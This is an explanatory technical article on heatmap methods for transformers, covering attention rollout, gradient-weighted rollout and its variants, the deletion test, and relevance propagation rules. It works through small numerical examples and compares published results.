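# Gradient-weighted attention and relevance propagation for transformer heatmaps

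## Transformer attention and the limits of rollout

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of vectors, with every position drawing information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and language models and image classifiers now use it too. Transformer predictions are commonly explained with a heatmap, which scores each piece of the input for one chosen output and can show, for example, which part of a photograph led to the label "dog". Attention rollout builds a heatmap by multiplying weights that the model already computes, and the result is the same for every label. Two other families of methods, gradient weighting of attention and relevance propagation, produce heatmaps that depend on the label. All of these methods work on the same few parts of the network.

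### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer takes its input as tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to images with the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position.

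Many classifiers start the sequence with an extra token, [CLS], that corresponds to no word or patch. Its state after the last layer feeds the classification head, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes for the language model BERT. The head returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A model that writes text has one logit for each candidate next token instead of one for each class.

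The gradient of a logit with respect to some number inside the network is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly. If raising the number by 0.01 raises the "dog" logit by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Unlike an attention weight, a gradient can be negative and is always specific to one logit.

Attention itself starts from three learned matrices, which map each token's vector to a query, a key and a value. With these stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, one attention head computes

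A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because they suspected that large products push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. The softmax runs along each row, so the entries of a row are non-negative and sum to one: two scores of 0.405 and 0 become weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Row i of the attention map A says how much token i draws from every token, and row i of O is the matching weighted average of the value vectors.

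A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, 12 in the base-size ViT. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, writes the contribution of head h as AₕVₕWₕ, where Wₕ is that head's slice of a final learned projection. The layer sums these contributions, and a skip connection adds the attention block's input to the result. An MLP, a two-layer network with its own skip connection, then processes each token separately.

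Normalisation keeps the vectors at a stable scale. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies learned weights. The 2017 design applies it after the addition, as LayerNorm(x + f(x)), where f is the attention block or the MLP. This arrangement is called post-norm. ViT uses pre-norm, which applies it before the block, as x + f(LayerNorm(x)). *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard and attributes this to more stable training; *Peri-LN* (2025) gives the language model Llama 3 as an example. The choice affects how credit is traced backward, because the skip path carries a token's vector upward unchanged under pre-norm, while post-norm rescales the sum at every step.

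### The rollout formula

The attention map of the last layer looks like a ready-made heatmap, but by that depth each vector is already a mixture of many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, saw the consequence in a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural: above the third layer the attention weights were almost uniform. Their remedy was to trace the weights back down to the input. They approximate a layer as X + AX, which equals (I + A)X with I the identity matrix standing for the skip connection, and halve the sum so that each row adds up to one again:

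Ã(ℓ) = ½(I + A(ℓ)), R = Ã(L) · Ã(L−1) · … · Ã(1)

Here A(ℓ) is the attention map of layer ℓ averaged over its heads, layer 1 is nearest the input, and R is the rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) uses this row-normalised form, in which the rows of R also sum to one. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) omits the factor of one half. This omission multiplies every entry by 2 to the power L without changing any ranking. The paper also numbers blocks from the output down, so its product, which begins with block 1, is in the same order as the one above.

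For a classifier, the heatmap is the [CLS] row of R without the [CLS] entry. In a ViT with 196 patches, the scores form a 14 by 14 grid. Interpolation then enlarges this grid to the size of the image.

A case with two tokens and two layers is small enough to do by hand.

| Matrix | Row of token 1 | Row of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower layer, attention | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Lower layer, averaged with identity | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.9) |
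| Upper layer, attention | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Upper layer, averaged with identity | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.05, 0.95) |
| Rollout, upper times lower | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.135, 0.865) |

Token 1's total weight on token 2, 0.375, is the sum of the contributions from two paths. On the first path, token 1 has a weight of 0.75 on itself in the upper layer and 0.2 on token 2 in the lower layer, which gives 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. On the second, token 1 has a weight of 0.25 on token 2 in the upper layer, and token 2 has a weight of 0.9 on itself in the lower layer, which gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Matrix multiplication computes these sums for every pair of tokens.

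Rollout assumes a half weight for the skip connection, and this choice can change which token ranks first. Multiplying the raw attention maps without the identity changes token 1's row to (0.4, 0.6), so the other token now ranks first. The formula does not account for the actual size of the skip path relative to the attention output in a given layer.

Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with a blank-out score, which replaces one token at a time with an "unknown" marker and measures how much the probability of the correct class changes. On 2,000 sentences of the verb task, the rank correlation with this score was 0.71 for rollout at the last layer and 0.29 for raw attention. Rollout had almost no advantage on DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, fine-tuned for sentiment, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They also proposed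 attention flow, a slower method that treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes a maximum flow.

### What the formula leaves out

A classifier applies class-specific weights only after the last attention layer, when its head multiplies the final [CLS] state by one set of weights per class. The rollout matrix R doesn't include those weights, so rollout returns the same map for "cat" and "dog", even for a photograph that contains both animals. Chefer and colleagues note that this follows from the formula, so it holds for any input and any model.

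Rollout also cannot represent evidence against a class. Softmax attention matrices and the identity matrix have no negative entries, so their sums and products have none either. A patch that lowers the "dog" logit can therefore receive a low or high score, but never a negative one.

Rollout discards the value vectors at its first step, when it writes a layer as X + AX. This assumes that each token passes on its own vector unchanged, whereas a real head passes on AₕVₕWₕ. Suppose one head gives [CLS] a weight of 0.5 on each of two patches, leaving the skip connection aside. After the output projection, the patches' value vectors are (4, 0) and (−2, 2), so the head returns (1, 1). If the "cat" logit reads the first coordinate and the "dog" logit reads the second, both logits equal 1. The first patch contributes 2 to "cat" and 0 to "dog", while the second contributes −1 to "cat" and 1 to "dog",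 but the attention row is (0.5, 0.5) for both logits. If the second value vector were a hundredth as long, that patch would contribute almost nothing to either logit, but its attention score would still be 0.5.

Real models do something close to this. Clark and colleagues (2019), cited by Rola, found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, which carries no content. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiplied the weights by the lengths of the transformed vectors they apply to, and found that BERT takes little from its special tokens. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why a model might do this. Since a row of A must sum to one, a head with nothing useful to add can place its weight on a token whose value vector is tiny, and the skip connection then carries the old state on almost unchanged.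 Rollout counts that weight in full. Consistent with this, *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) found that rollout maps of six language models concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and differed little between sentences. In models that read strictly left to right, the weights also pile up on the start of the text because earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, as Abnar and Zuidema anticipated.

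Rollout also omits the MLP and the normalisation. The MLP moves no information between tokens, but it can amplify, suppress or reverse the information a token carries into the next layer. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) add in *AttnLRP* that earlier research located language models' factual knowledge in MLP neurons.

Rola measured how far rollout can drift from the model, using the largest gap between any two rows of the rollout. The score runs from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with no overlap, and the two-token example scores 0.49. For the 24-layer image model DINOv2-L, the rollout averaged over 512 images scored 0.0022. Part of that closeness comes from the averaging, which can lower the score but not raise it. Taken literally, the score would mean that every patch ends up with nearly the same mixture of the input, and such a model could not label an image pixel by pixel or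 estimate depth. DINOv2-L does both, so whatever keeps its patches distinct must lie in the parts that rollout omits or in the skip connections, which DINOv2 weights with learned factors instead of one half. For the same reasons, Biccari and colleagues, who study rollout as a mathematical object, do not treat its scores as faithful attributions of the whole model.

Some of these problems can be fixed within rollout. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) traces much of the noise in the small image classifier DeiT-Tiny to its early layers and leaves those layers out of the product. That may give a cleaner map, but the map is still the same for every class. There is also a case for keeping rollout as it is. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) retains it because it directly reflects how the model routes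 information into [CLS], and tests it only against the class the model predicted. That seems fair for questions about routing, but explaining why one class beat another requires a different method.

### The deletion test

Arguments from a formula show what a heatmap cannot contain, but not how badly it misleads in practice. Most papers measure that with the deletion test, also known as pixel flipping. The test measures how well a heatmap matches what the model uses, a property called fidelity or, in most papers, faithfulness. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) credits the test to Samek and colleagues in 2015.

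The procedure removes inputs in the order the heatmap ranks them, most relevant first, by overwriting them with a filler such as a constant colour. After each step it records the model's score for the chosen class. A good ranking makes the score fall steeply, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. A second run removes the least relevant inputs first. A good ranking then keeps the score high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better.

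An image of three patches might have a class probability of 0.9 when intact and 0.1 with every patch removed. Deleting patches from the highest-ranked to the lowest might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.375. Deleting them in the opposite order might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.625. If these means are used as the areas under the two curves, the area between the curves is 0.25. The reversed ranking would score −0.25, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

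Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) argue for using this difference in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. An image covered in grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the score may reflect the squares as much as the loss of evidence. The size of the drop also depends on how the model was trained. Of two networks with the same architecture, one had learned to ignore constant patches and still classified heavily masked images correctly, while the other lost confidence much sooner. Blücher and colleagues ranked a handful of heatmap methods under 40 combinations of filler, patch count and model. Removing the most relevant inputs first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. The area between the curves produced only 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked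 methods. Subtracting one area from the other helps because the score of a random ordering, which varies with the filler, contributes to both areas and cancels. Achtibat and colleagues use this version for their comparisons.

Other details vary between papers. Chefer and colleagues record classification accuracy instead of the class score, and they measure the area under the curve from 10% to 90% of pixels removed, whereas the 2015 procedure masked at most 15%. Raw areas from different papers are therefore not comparable. Chefer and colleagues also run the test twice, once for the predicted class and once for the true class. When the two classes differ, a class-dependent map can rank the pixels differently for each. Rollout gives the same ranking for both, and Chefer and colleagues leave it out of the second run.

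## Weighting attention maps by gradients

Multiplying attention weights by the gradients of a class's logit makes the heatmap depend on the class, because each class has its own logit and gradients. The approach comes from Grad-CAM, a 2017 method for convolutional networks, which represent an image as a stack of feature maps called channels. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the gradient of the class logit, averaged over all positions in that channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero.

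### Grad-CAM on the last attention layer

A Vision Transformer has no such channels, and the most obvious substitute does not work. Since the classification head reads only the final [CLS] vector, the gradient of the logit with respect to the last layer's output is zero at every patch. In their 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues avoid this by going back one step, to the last layer's attention maps. They take the [CLS] row of each head, drop the [CLS] entry, arrange the rest as a grid of patches and treat each head as a channel. If aₕ is that row for head h and gₕ is the gradient of the logit with respect to it, the heatmap is

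(Σₕ mean(gₕ) · aₕ)⁺

where the ⁺ sets negative values to zero.

In this example, a photograph has three patches, which show a cat, a dog and background. The model has one layer with two heads, and [CLS] attends only to the patches. Each triple below lists the values for cat, dog and background in that order.

| Quantity | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) |
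| Gradient of "cat" logit | (2, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | |
| Attention × "cat" gradient | (1.2, 0, 0) | (0, −0.6, 0) | (0.6, −0.3, 0) |
| The same, negatives set to zero | (1.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |
| Gradient of "dog" logit | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | |
| Attention × "dog" gradient | (−0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 1.2, 0) | (−0.3, 0.6, 0) |
| The same, negatives set to zero | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1.2, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) |

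Rollout takes a plain average of the attention rows, which does not distinguish the cat from the dog. Grad-CAM distinguishes them by weighting each head's attention by its mean gradient. For "cat", the mean gradients of the two heads are 2/3 and −1/3, and the weighted sum is (0.37, −0.13, 0.10), or (0.37, 0, 0.10) after clipping. The background gets a score of 0.10 even though its gradient is zero in both heads, because averaging spreads the cat patch's gradient over everything that head 1 attends to. This may also be why Grad-CAM often highlighted words that supported the opposite verdict when Chefer and colleagues applied it to BERT on film reviews.

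### Gradient-weighted rollout

The next step is to give every attention weight its own gradient and to include all the layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, do both. Other papers call their method GAE, Grad×AttnRoll or CheferCAM; the descriptive name is gradient-weighted rollout. For each layer it computes

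Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where ∇A holds the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to each attention weight and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A matrix R starts as the identity, and each layer updates it, from the input upward:

R ← R + ĀR

This is the same as multiplying the matrices I + Ā across layers, as in rollout, but with Ā in place of the averaged attention map. The heatmap is again the [CLS] row of R. The example has only one layer, so the heatmap is (0.6, 0, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0.6, 0) for "dog", with a score of zero for the background in both.

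The gradient also brings back the value vectors that rollout leaves out. The head's output for token i is oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, so by the chain rule

∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂oᵢ) · vⱼ

where y is the logit. A token with a tiny value vector has a gradient close to zero, however much attention it receives. In the earlier example of two patches with equal attention, the "cat" gradients are 4 and −2, and multiplying them by the weight of 0.5 gives exactly the two patches' contributions to the logit.

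### What the product estimates

An attention weight Aᵢⱼ can be treated as a link from one token to another. Removing the link sets the weight to zero, which lowers the logit y by approximately Aᵢⱼ times ∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ. This first-order estimate would be exact if the logit depended linearly on the weight, but the layers above are not linear.

The estimate fails most clearly where the gradient saturates. Suppose the cat link in head 1 supplies evidence of 2a when its weight is a, but the layers above pass on no more than 1. At a = 0.6 the evidence is 1.2, so a slight change in the weight has no effect, and both the gradient and its product with the weight are zero. Removing the link would still lower the logit by 1. Averaging the gradient as the weight grows from zero to 0.6 corrects this. The gradient is 2 up to a weight of 0.5 and zero after that, so its average is about 1.67, and multiplying that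 by 0.6 gives the actual drop of 1.

*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) scores attention links in this way and compares the result with a first-order score for deciding which heads to prune. The two methods mostly gave similar results. But on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with only 10% of the heads left was about 60% using averaged gradients and about 40% using the first-order score. Pruning tests whole heads, not heatmaps, but this gap suggests that the first-order estimate is less reliable when the change to the model is large.

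The product also treats each weight as free to change by itself, although the softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1. If [CLS] stopped attending to the background in head 1 and the softmax redistributed that 0.3 in proportion to the remaining weights, the weight on the cat would rise from 0.6 to 0.86. The "cat" logit would then rise by 0.51, assuming it stays linear in the weights. The product still gives the background link a score of zero because it includes only the effect of the information the link carries, not the effect of taking weight away from other links.

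Clipping also removes evidence against a class. In the "cat" map, the dog patch has an average product of −0.3, but clipping makes it look as neutral as the background. Because the method clips each head before averaging, a patch that lowers the logit on balance can even rank above one that has no effect. For example, products of 0.6 in one head and −1.2 in the other average to −0.3, but clipping first gives an average of 0.3.

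With several layers, the scores also depend on the scale of the logits. The gradient in a lower layer already covers a link's whole effect on the logit, including the effect that passes through later attention. Multiplying the matrices weights the same route again by the gradients of the upper layers. Suppose patch P gets 0.02 from one-link routes, while patch Q gets 0.01 from one-link routes and 0.005 from two-link routes. P leads by 0.02 to 0.015. Multiplying every logit by 10 would not change the predicted class, but it would multiply the one-link routes by 10 and the two-link routes by 100. Q would then lead by 0.6 to 0.2. The scores in R are useful for ranking, but they are not shares of the logit.

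### Models with more than one attention stream

Rollout was designed for self-attention, in which tokens attend to tokens in the same sequence. Many models that combine text and images also use cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. The 2021 paper extends the method to these models by keeping a separate matrix for each pair of sequences. R(s,q) records how much the tokens of sequence q have influenced the tokens of sequence s. R(s,s) starts as the identity. When s and q differ, R(s,q) starts at zero because the sequences have not yet mixed.

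A self-attention layer in sequence s mixes everything its tokens already hold, including what they took from the other sequence:

R(s,s) ← R(s,s) + Ā·R(s,s)

R(s,q) ← R(s,q) + Ā·R(s,q)

Cross-attention from s to q needs a normalisation step first. Gradients tend to make Ā small, so the identity matrix would outweigh everything that self-attention has added to it. Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity from R(s,s), rescale each remaining row to sum to one and add the identity back. For a first row of (1.02, 0.03, 0.05), the remainder is (0.02, 0.03, 0.05), which rescales to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the result is (1.2, 0.3, 0.5). With N for the normalised matrices and ᵀ for the transpose, the updates are

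R(s,q) ← R(s,q) + N(s,s)ᵀ·Ā·N(q,q)

R(s,s) ← R(s,s) + Ā·R(q,s)

The factor N(q,q) accounts for the mixing that has already happened in q, and the second update adds any content from s that returns to s through q. The factor N(s,s)ᵀ is harder to justify. It adds to each token of s what other positions receive from q, in proportion to how much of that token they contain. Tracing paths as rollout does would give only Ā·N(q,q).

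Which updates a model needs depends on its design. VisualBERT joins text and image tokens into one sequence, so the original rule is enough. LXMERT processes text and images separately and links them by cross-attention, so it needs all four updates. Its [CLS] token belongs to the text, so the [CLS] row of R(text, text) scores the words and the [CLS] row of R(text, image) scores the image regions.

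DETR, an object detector, has an encoder that processes the image and a decoder whose tokens each stand for one possible object. The decoder attends to the encoder's output, but not vice versa, so the last update is not needed. Row j of R(decoder, encoder) is the heatmap for the j-th detected object.

Chefer and colleagues tested VisualBERT and LXMERT on 10,000 randomly chosen visual question answering examples. They ran the deletion test separately on image and text tokens and measured accuracy. For DETR, they turned heatmaps into object masks. The baselines include Transformer Attribution and partial LRP. Transformer Attribution, their 2020 method, multiplies gradients by propagated relevance rather than by attention. Partial LRP passes relevance back by fixed rules, but only as far as the last attention map.

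| Method | LXMERT image, least relevant first (higher is better) | LXMERT image, most relevant first (lower is better) | LXMERT text, least relevant first (higher is better) | LXMERT text, most relevant first (lower is better) | DETR masks, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 | 13.1 |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 | 7.2 |
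| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 45.15 | 24.22 | 4.7 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 | 5.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 59.21 | 37.99 | 34.14 | 2.3 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 | 0.1 |

On LXMERT's text, the area between the two curves is 27.1 for gradient-weighted rollout and 26.6 for Transformer Attribution. For plain rollout it is −7.2, which is worse than a random order. The first two scores are close, as expected, because both methods mostly apply the same self-attention rule here. Using propagated relevance within the new method made almost no difference on text and slightly worsened the image result. On VisualBERT, for which the paper gives curves but no table of areas, the two gradient methods were also close, though gradient-weighted rollout was clearly ahead in one text test.

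The image scores are closer together because LXMERT can often answer from the question alone, so accuracy stays fairly high even when every image region is removed. The area between the curves is still 12.1 for gradient-weighted rollout, compared with 8.7 for Transformer Attribution and 1.4 for rollout.

The gap is widest for DETR. Chefer and colleagues took the 5,000 MSCOCO validation images and kept detections with a probability above 50%. An automatic threshold split each heatmap into object and background. The resulting object mask counted as correct if its intersection with the true object was at least 20% of their union. The usual minimum is 50%, but they lowered it because at a stricter setting the baselines did little better than chance and their own method scored only two to three times chance. They also left out small objects. The test measures whether a heatmap covers the object,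 which may not be exactly what the detector used. The baselines were also at a disadvantage because none had rules for cross-attention, so Chefer and colleagues had to adapt them.

Keeping the skip connection in the calculation matters far more than the details of normalisation. When each update replaced the old matrix instead of adding to it, average precision on DETR fell from 13.1 to 0.1, and on LXMERT the two deletion orders gave practically equal areas, as a random ranking would. Without normalisation, precision on DETR fell only to 11.7, and without the two self-attention factors in the cross-attention update it fell to 11.5. This last test removed both factors together, so it does not show whether N(s,s)ᵀ is useful.

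### Later variants

Later methods change what the gradient multiplies, which layers are included and whether negative values are kept. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) drops the attention weight and uses the clipped gradient as the score. For each layer, it averages the token vectors, applies the classifier to that average and takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the same layer's attention map. It then averages the clipped gradients over heads, rows of the map and layers. This involves no matrix product, so it avoids the scale problem of gradient-weighted rollout.

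In the cat-and-dog example, the clipped gradients alone give (1, 0, 0) for "cat". With the same gradient, the score would not change if the weight on the cat were 0.01 instead of 0.6. LeGrad shows where more attention would raise the class score, so a patch can rank high even if the model barely uses it. The method also assumes that a classifier trained on final states works on intermediate ones. It has the advantage of not depending on [CLS]. For models that pool their patches with a separate attention layer, Bousselham and colleagues use the gradients of that layer's attention map.

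Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, replace the softmax with a sigmoid when computing the heatmap, but the model itself still runs with the softmax. They observed that when similar patches in a uniform background match each other strongly, the softmax can produce a sharp peak at one point there, which then dominates the heatmap. Their method applies the sigmoid to each raw attention score in the [CLS] row, multiplies the result by the clipped gradient and sums over all heads and layers. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 under the softmax but 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50 under the sigmoid.

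In the smoother map, a link that carries 2% of the attention enters the product with a factor of 0.50, so the product no longer estimates the effect of removing the link. Leem and Seo justify using the softmax gradient with sigmoid scores by assuming that the two functions change at about the same rate. For the three scores above, the ratios of the two functions' slopes are 6.5, 1.0 and 0.06, so the assumption is weakest for the peaked rows that the method is meant to correct. Their formula also follows the gradient only along the skip connections past later attention blocks, so it leaves out any effect that a link has through those blocks.

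Negative evidence returns in a contrastive version of gradient-weighted rollout. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, remove the clipping and take gradients of the class probability instead of the logit. The gradient of the probability p of class t is

∇pₜ = pₜ(∇yₜ − Σₛ pₛ∇yₛ)

where the sum runs over all classes. It therefore subtracts whatever supports the other likely classes. If "cat" and "dog" each have a probability of 0.5, the "cat" map in the example is (0.225, −0.225, 0) and the "dog" map is its exact opposite.

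This works best when the model assigns similar probabilities to the competing classes. As one probability approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero. At 0.99 for "cat", the scores in the example are about 25 times smaller than at 0.5. On a ViT trained to recognise food, the contrastive maps separated rice from noodles more sharply when the two dishes had similar probabilities, and they looked much like the ordinary maps when one class dominated. Eriksson and colleagues judged the ViT maps only by eye. Multiplying unclipped matrices can also turn evidence against a class into support for it, since a route through two links with scores of −0.5 each receives +0.25.

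Adding the layers instead of multiplying them avoids that problem. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) does this in a method called BiCAM. For each patch, BiCAM multiplies the value vector by the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's [CLS] output. By the chain rule given earlier, this product equals the logit's gradient with respect to the attention weight. BiCAM is therefore the unclipped product of attention and gradient, summed over heads and layers, with two changes. It uses only the last two-thirds of the layers, and it softens the attention by halving the raw scores before the softmax. In the example, BiCAM gives (0.95, −0.47, 0) for "cat", so the dog counts against the cat and the background is neutral.

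Su and Luo interpret a negative score to mean that slightly strengthening the patch's contribution would lower the logit, not that the logit would rise if the patch were absent. There is some evidence that negative scores fall on meaningful places. In Pascal VOC photographs with several labelled objects, the negative region and the objects other than the queried one had an intersection over union of 26%, compared with 37% for the positive region and the queried object. On COCO the figures were only 11% and 30%. The choice of layers favours this overlap. Using eight of the 12 layers gave 37% for the positive region, while using all 12 gave 28% but did slightly better in the deletion test.

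| Method | What enters the score | Layers | Negative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on attention | Attention × mean gradient of the head | Last only | Removed after summing heads |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Attention × its own gradient | All, multiplied | Removed in each head |
| LeGrad | Gradient alone | All, averaged | Removed in each head |
| Attention Guided CAM | Sigmoid of raw score × gradient | All, summed | Removed in each head |
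| Contrastive gradient-weighted rollout | Attention × gradient of the probability | All, multiplied | Kept |
| BiCAM | Softened attention × gradient | Last two-thirds, summed | Kept |

### One name for many calculations

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, audited 175 papers that use Grad-CAM or a closely related method, and found that "Grad-CAM" on a Vision Transformer can mean many different calculations. They list six places in a transformer layer that could stand in for a convolutional feature map: the normalised input, the attention map, the output of a head, the normalised input to the MLP, the MLP's output and the output of the whole layer. The weights can come from the gradient at [CLS] or from an average over the patches. With 12 layers, these choices alone give 144 possible heatmaps for a single image and class.

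When Wall and colleagues drew these maps for a photograph of a terrier, some covered the dog, some covered its surroundings and others looked almost inverted. Maps from the last layer that averaged gradients over patches could be nearly blank, for the same reason that led Chefer and colleagues to use attention maps.

Published versions vary just as much. A widely used software library takes the normalised input and treats the vector's dimensions as channels. ALBEF, a model for images and text, uses cross-attention maps and the gradient of an image-text matching score. A paper on lung nodules averages the gradient over the dimensions of each patch's vector, which gives one weight per patch instead of one per channel. Plug-and-Play VQA, which answers questions about images, multiplies each cross-attention weight by its own positive gradient. Apart from a sum over the words of the text, this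 gives the matrix Ā of gradient-weighted rollout for a single layer.

Few papers say which version they used. Of the 175 papers that Wall and colleagues checked, 101 cited only Grad-CAM methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM at all. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on a paper that did. Most used the maps only as illustrations, but 23 built them into a larger system and 17 used them for measurement, where an undocumented choice of layer can change the results. Wall and colleagues assessed how well papers describe their calculation but did not test which version is the most faithful.

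The ambiguity also affects comparisons between methods, because Grad-CAM is a standard baseline. Chefer and colleagues apply it to the attention map of the last layer. Eriksson and colleagues apply it to the outputs of late attention blocks, and most of their maps bore no visible relation to the image. Bousselham and colleagues, in one of their tests, tried it on every layer and reported the best result. A low score for "Grad-CAM" in one of these papers is weak evidence about the versions in the other two.

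## Relevance rules for linear layers, activations and skip connections

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as a fixed amount and divides it among the inputs, unlike gradient-weighted rollout. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, two years before the transformer.

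### Relevance and conservation

Relevance is the share of the chosen logit credited to a neuron, token or pixel. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the logit. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, and a neuron that feeds several others adds up what it gets from them. If Rᵢ←ⱼ is the amount that neuron j passes down to its input i, the two conditions are

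Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ and Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

Together, the relevance rules keep the total relevance the same in every layer, a property called conservation. A token's score is the sum of the relevance values over the entries of its vector. If the logit is 6, the input tokens' scores sum to 6, and a token with a score of 3 accounts for half of the logit.

Conservation does not determine how to divide the relevance. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two extreme examples of heatmaps that conserve the total for any image and any model without explaining the output. One spreads the output evenly over all pixels, and the other puts all of it on the first pixel.

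The same freedom exists at a single neuron. Take inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 1 and −0.5 and no bias. The inputs contribute 2 and −0.5, so the output is 1.5. If the neuron's relevance is also 1.5, all of these splits conserve it:

| How the neuron divides 1.5 | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| By the absolute size of the contributions | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Among positive contributions only | 1.5 | 0 |
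| By the signed contributions | 2 | −0.5 |

Bach and colleagues use splitting relevance by absolute size as a counterexample. It gives every input of a linear classifier relevance with the same sign as the output, so the heatmap could never show evidence against the class. The signed split gives each input the amount it added to the sum.

Even a sensible split of relevance may not predict how the output changes when an input is removed. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ capped at 1, and both inputs are 1. By symmetry, each input gets a relevance of 0.5, but removing either one leaves the output at 1. Conservation requires the relevances to sum to 1, but the effects of the two single removals sum to 0, so no heatmap that conserves relevance can match those effects.

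*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a broader result for sufficiently rich classes of models. Even if a method's scores sum to the change in output from a baseline input and the method treats non-interacting features separately, a user may do no better than random guessing at finding a change that would alter the decision or at spotting a spurious feature. The theorem does not apply directly to LRP, which has no baseline, but the capped sum similarly does not guarantee that the scores will be useful. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops the requirement of a fixed total as too restrictive.

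### The ε-rule for linear layers

A linear layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is the bias. When the neuron's relevance equals its output, the signed split hands each input its own contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ. When the relevance is some other amount, every contribution scales by the same factor, Rⱼ/zⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

With a relevance of 3 instead of 1.5, the example neuron passes down 4 and −1. With a relevance of −1.5, it passes down −2 and 0.5. The second input now gets positive relevance because it lowers the output of a neuron that counts against the class.

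The division causes trouble when large contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 2 and −1.99 give an output of 0.01, and a relevance of 1 then splits into 200 and −199. The ε-rule therefore adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the sign of zⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the same neuron passes down relevances of 18.2 and −18.1. These sum to 0.09, so ε absorbs 91% of the relevance. At the example neuron with output 1.5, the same ε absorbs about 6%.

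Biases absorb relevance too. If the example neuron has a bias of 0.5, its output is 2. When its relevance is also 2, the inputs still receive 2 and −0.5, and the bias receives the remaining 0.5. Counting the bias as an extra input conserves the total relevance, but the bias's share never reaches the heatmap. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the token scores therefore sum exactly to the logit only in a model whose biases are all zero. Setting the biases to zero is a useful test of an LRP program.

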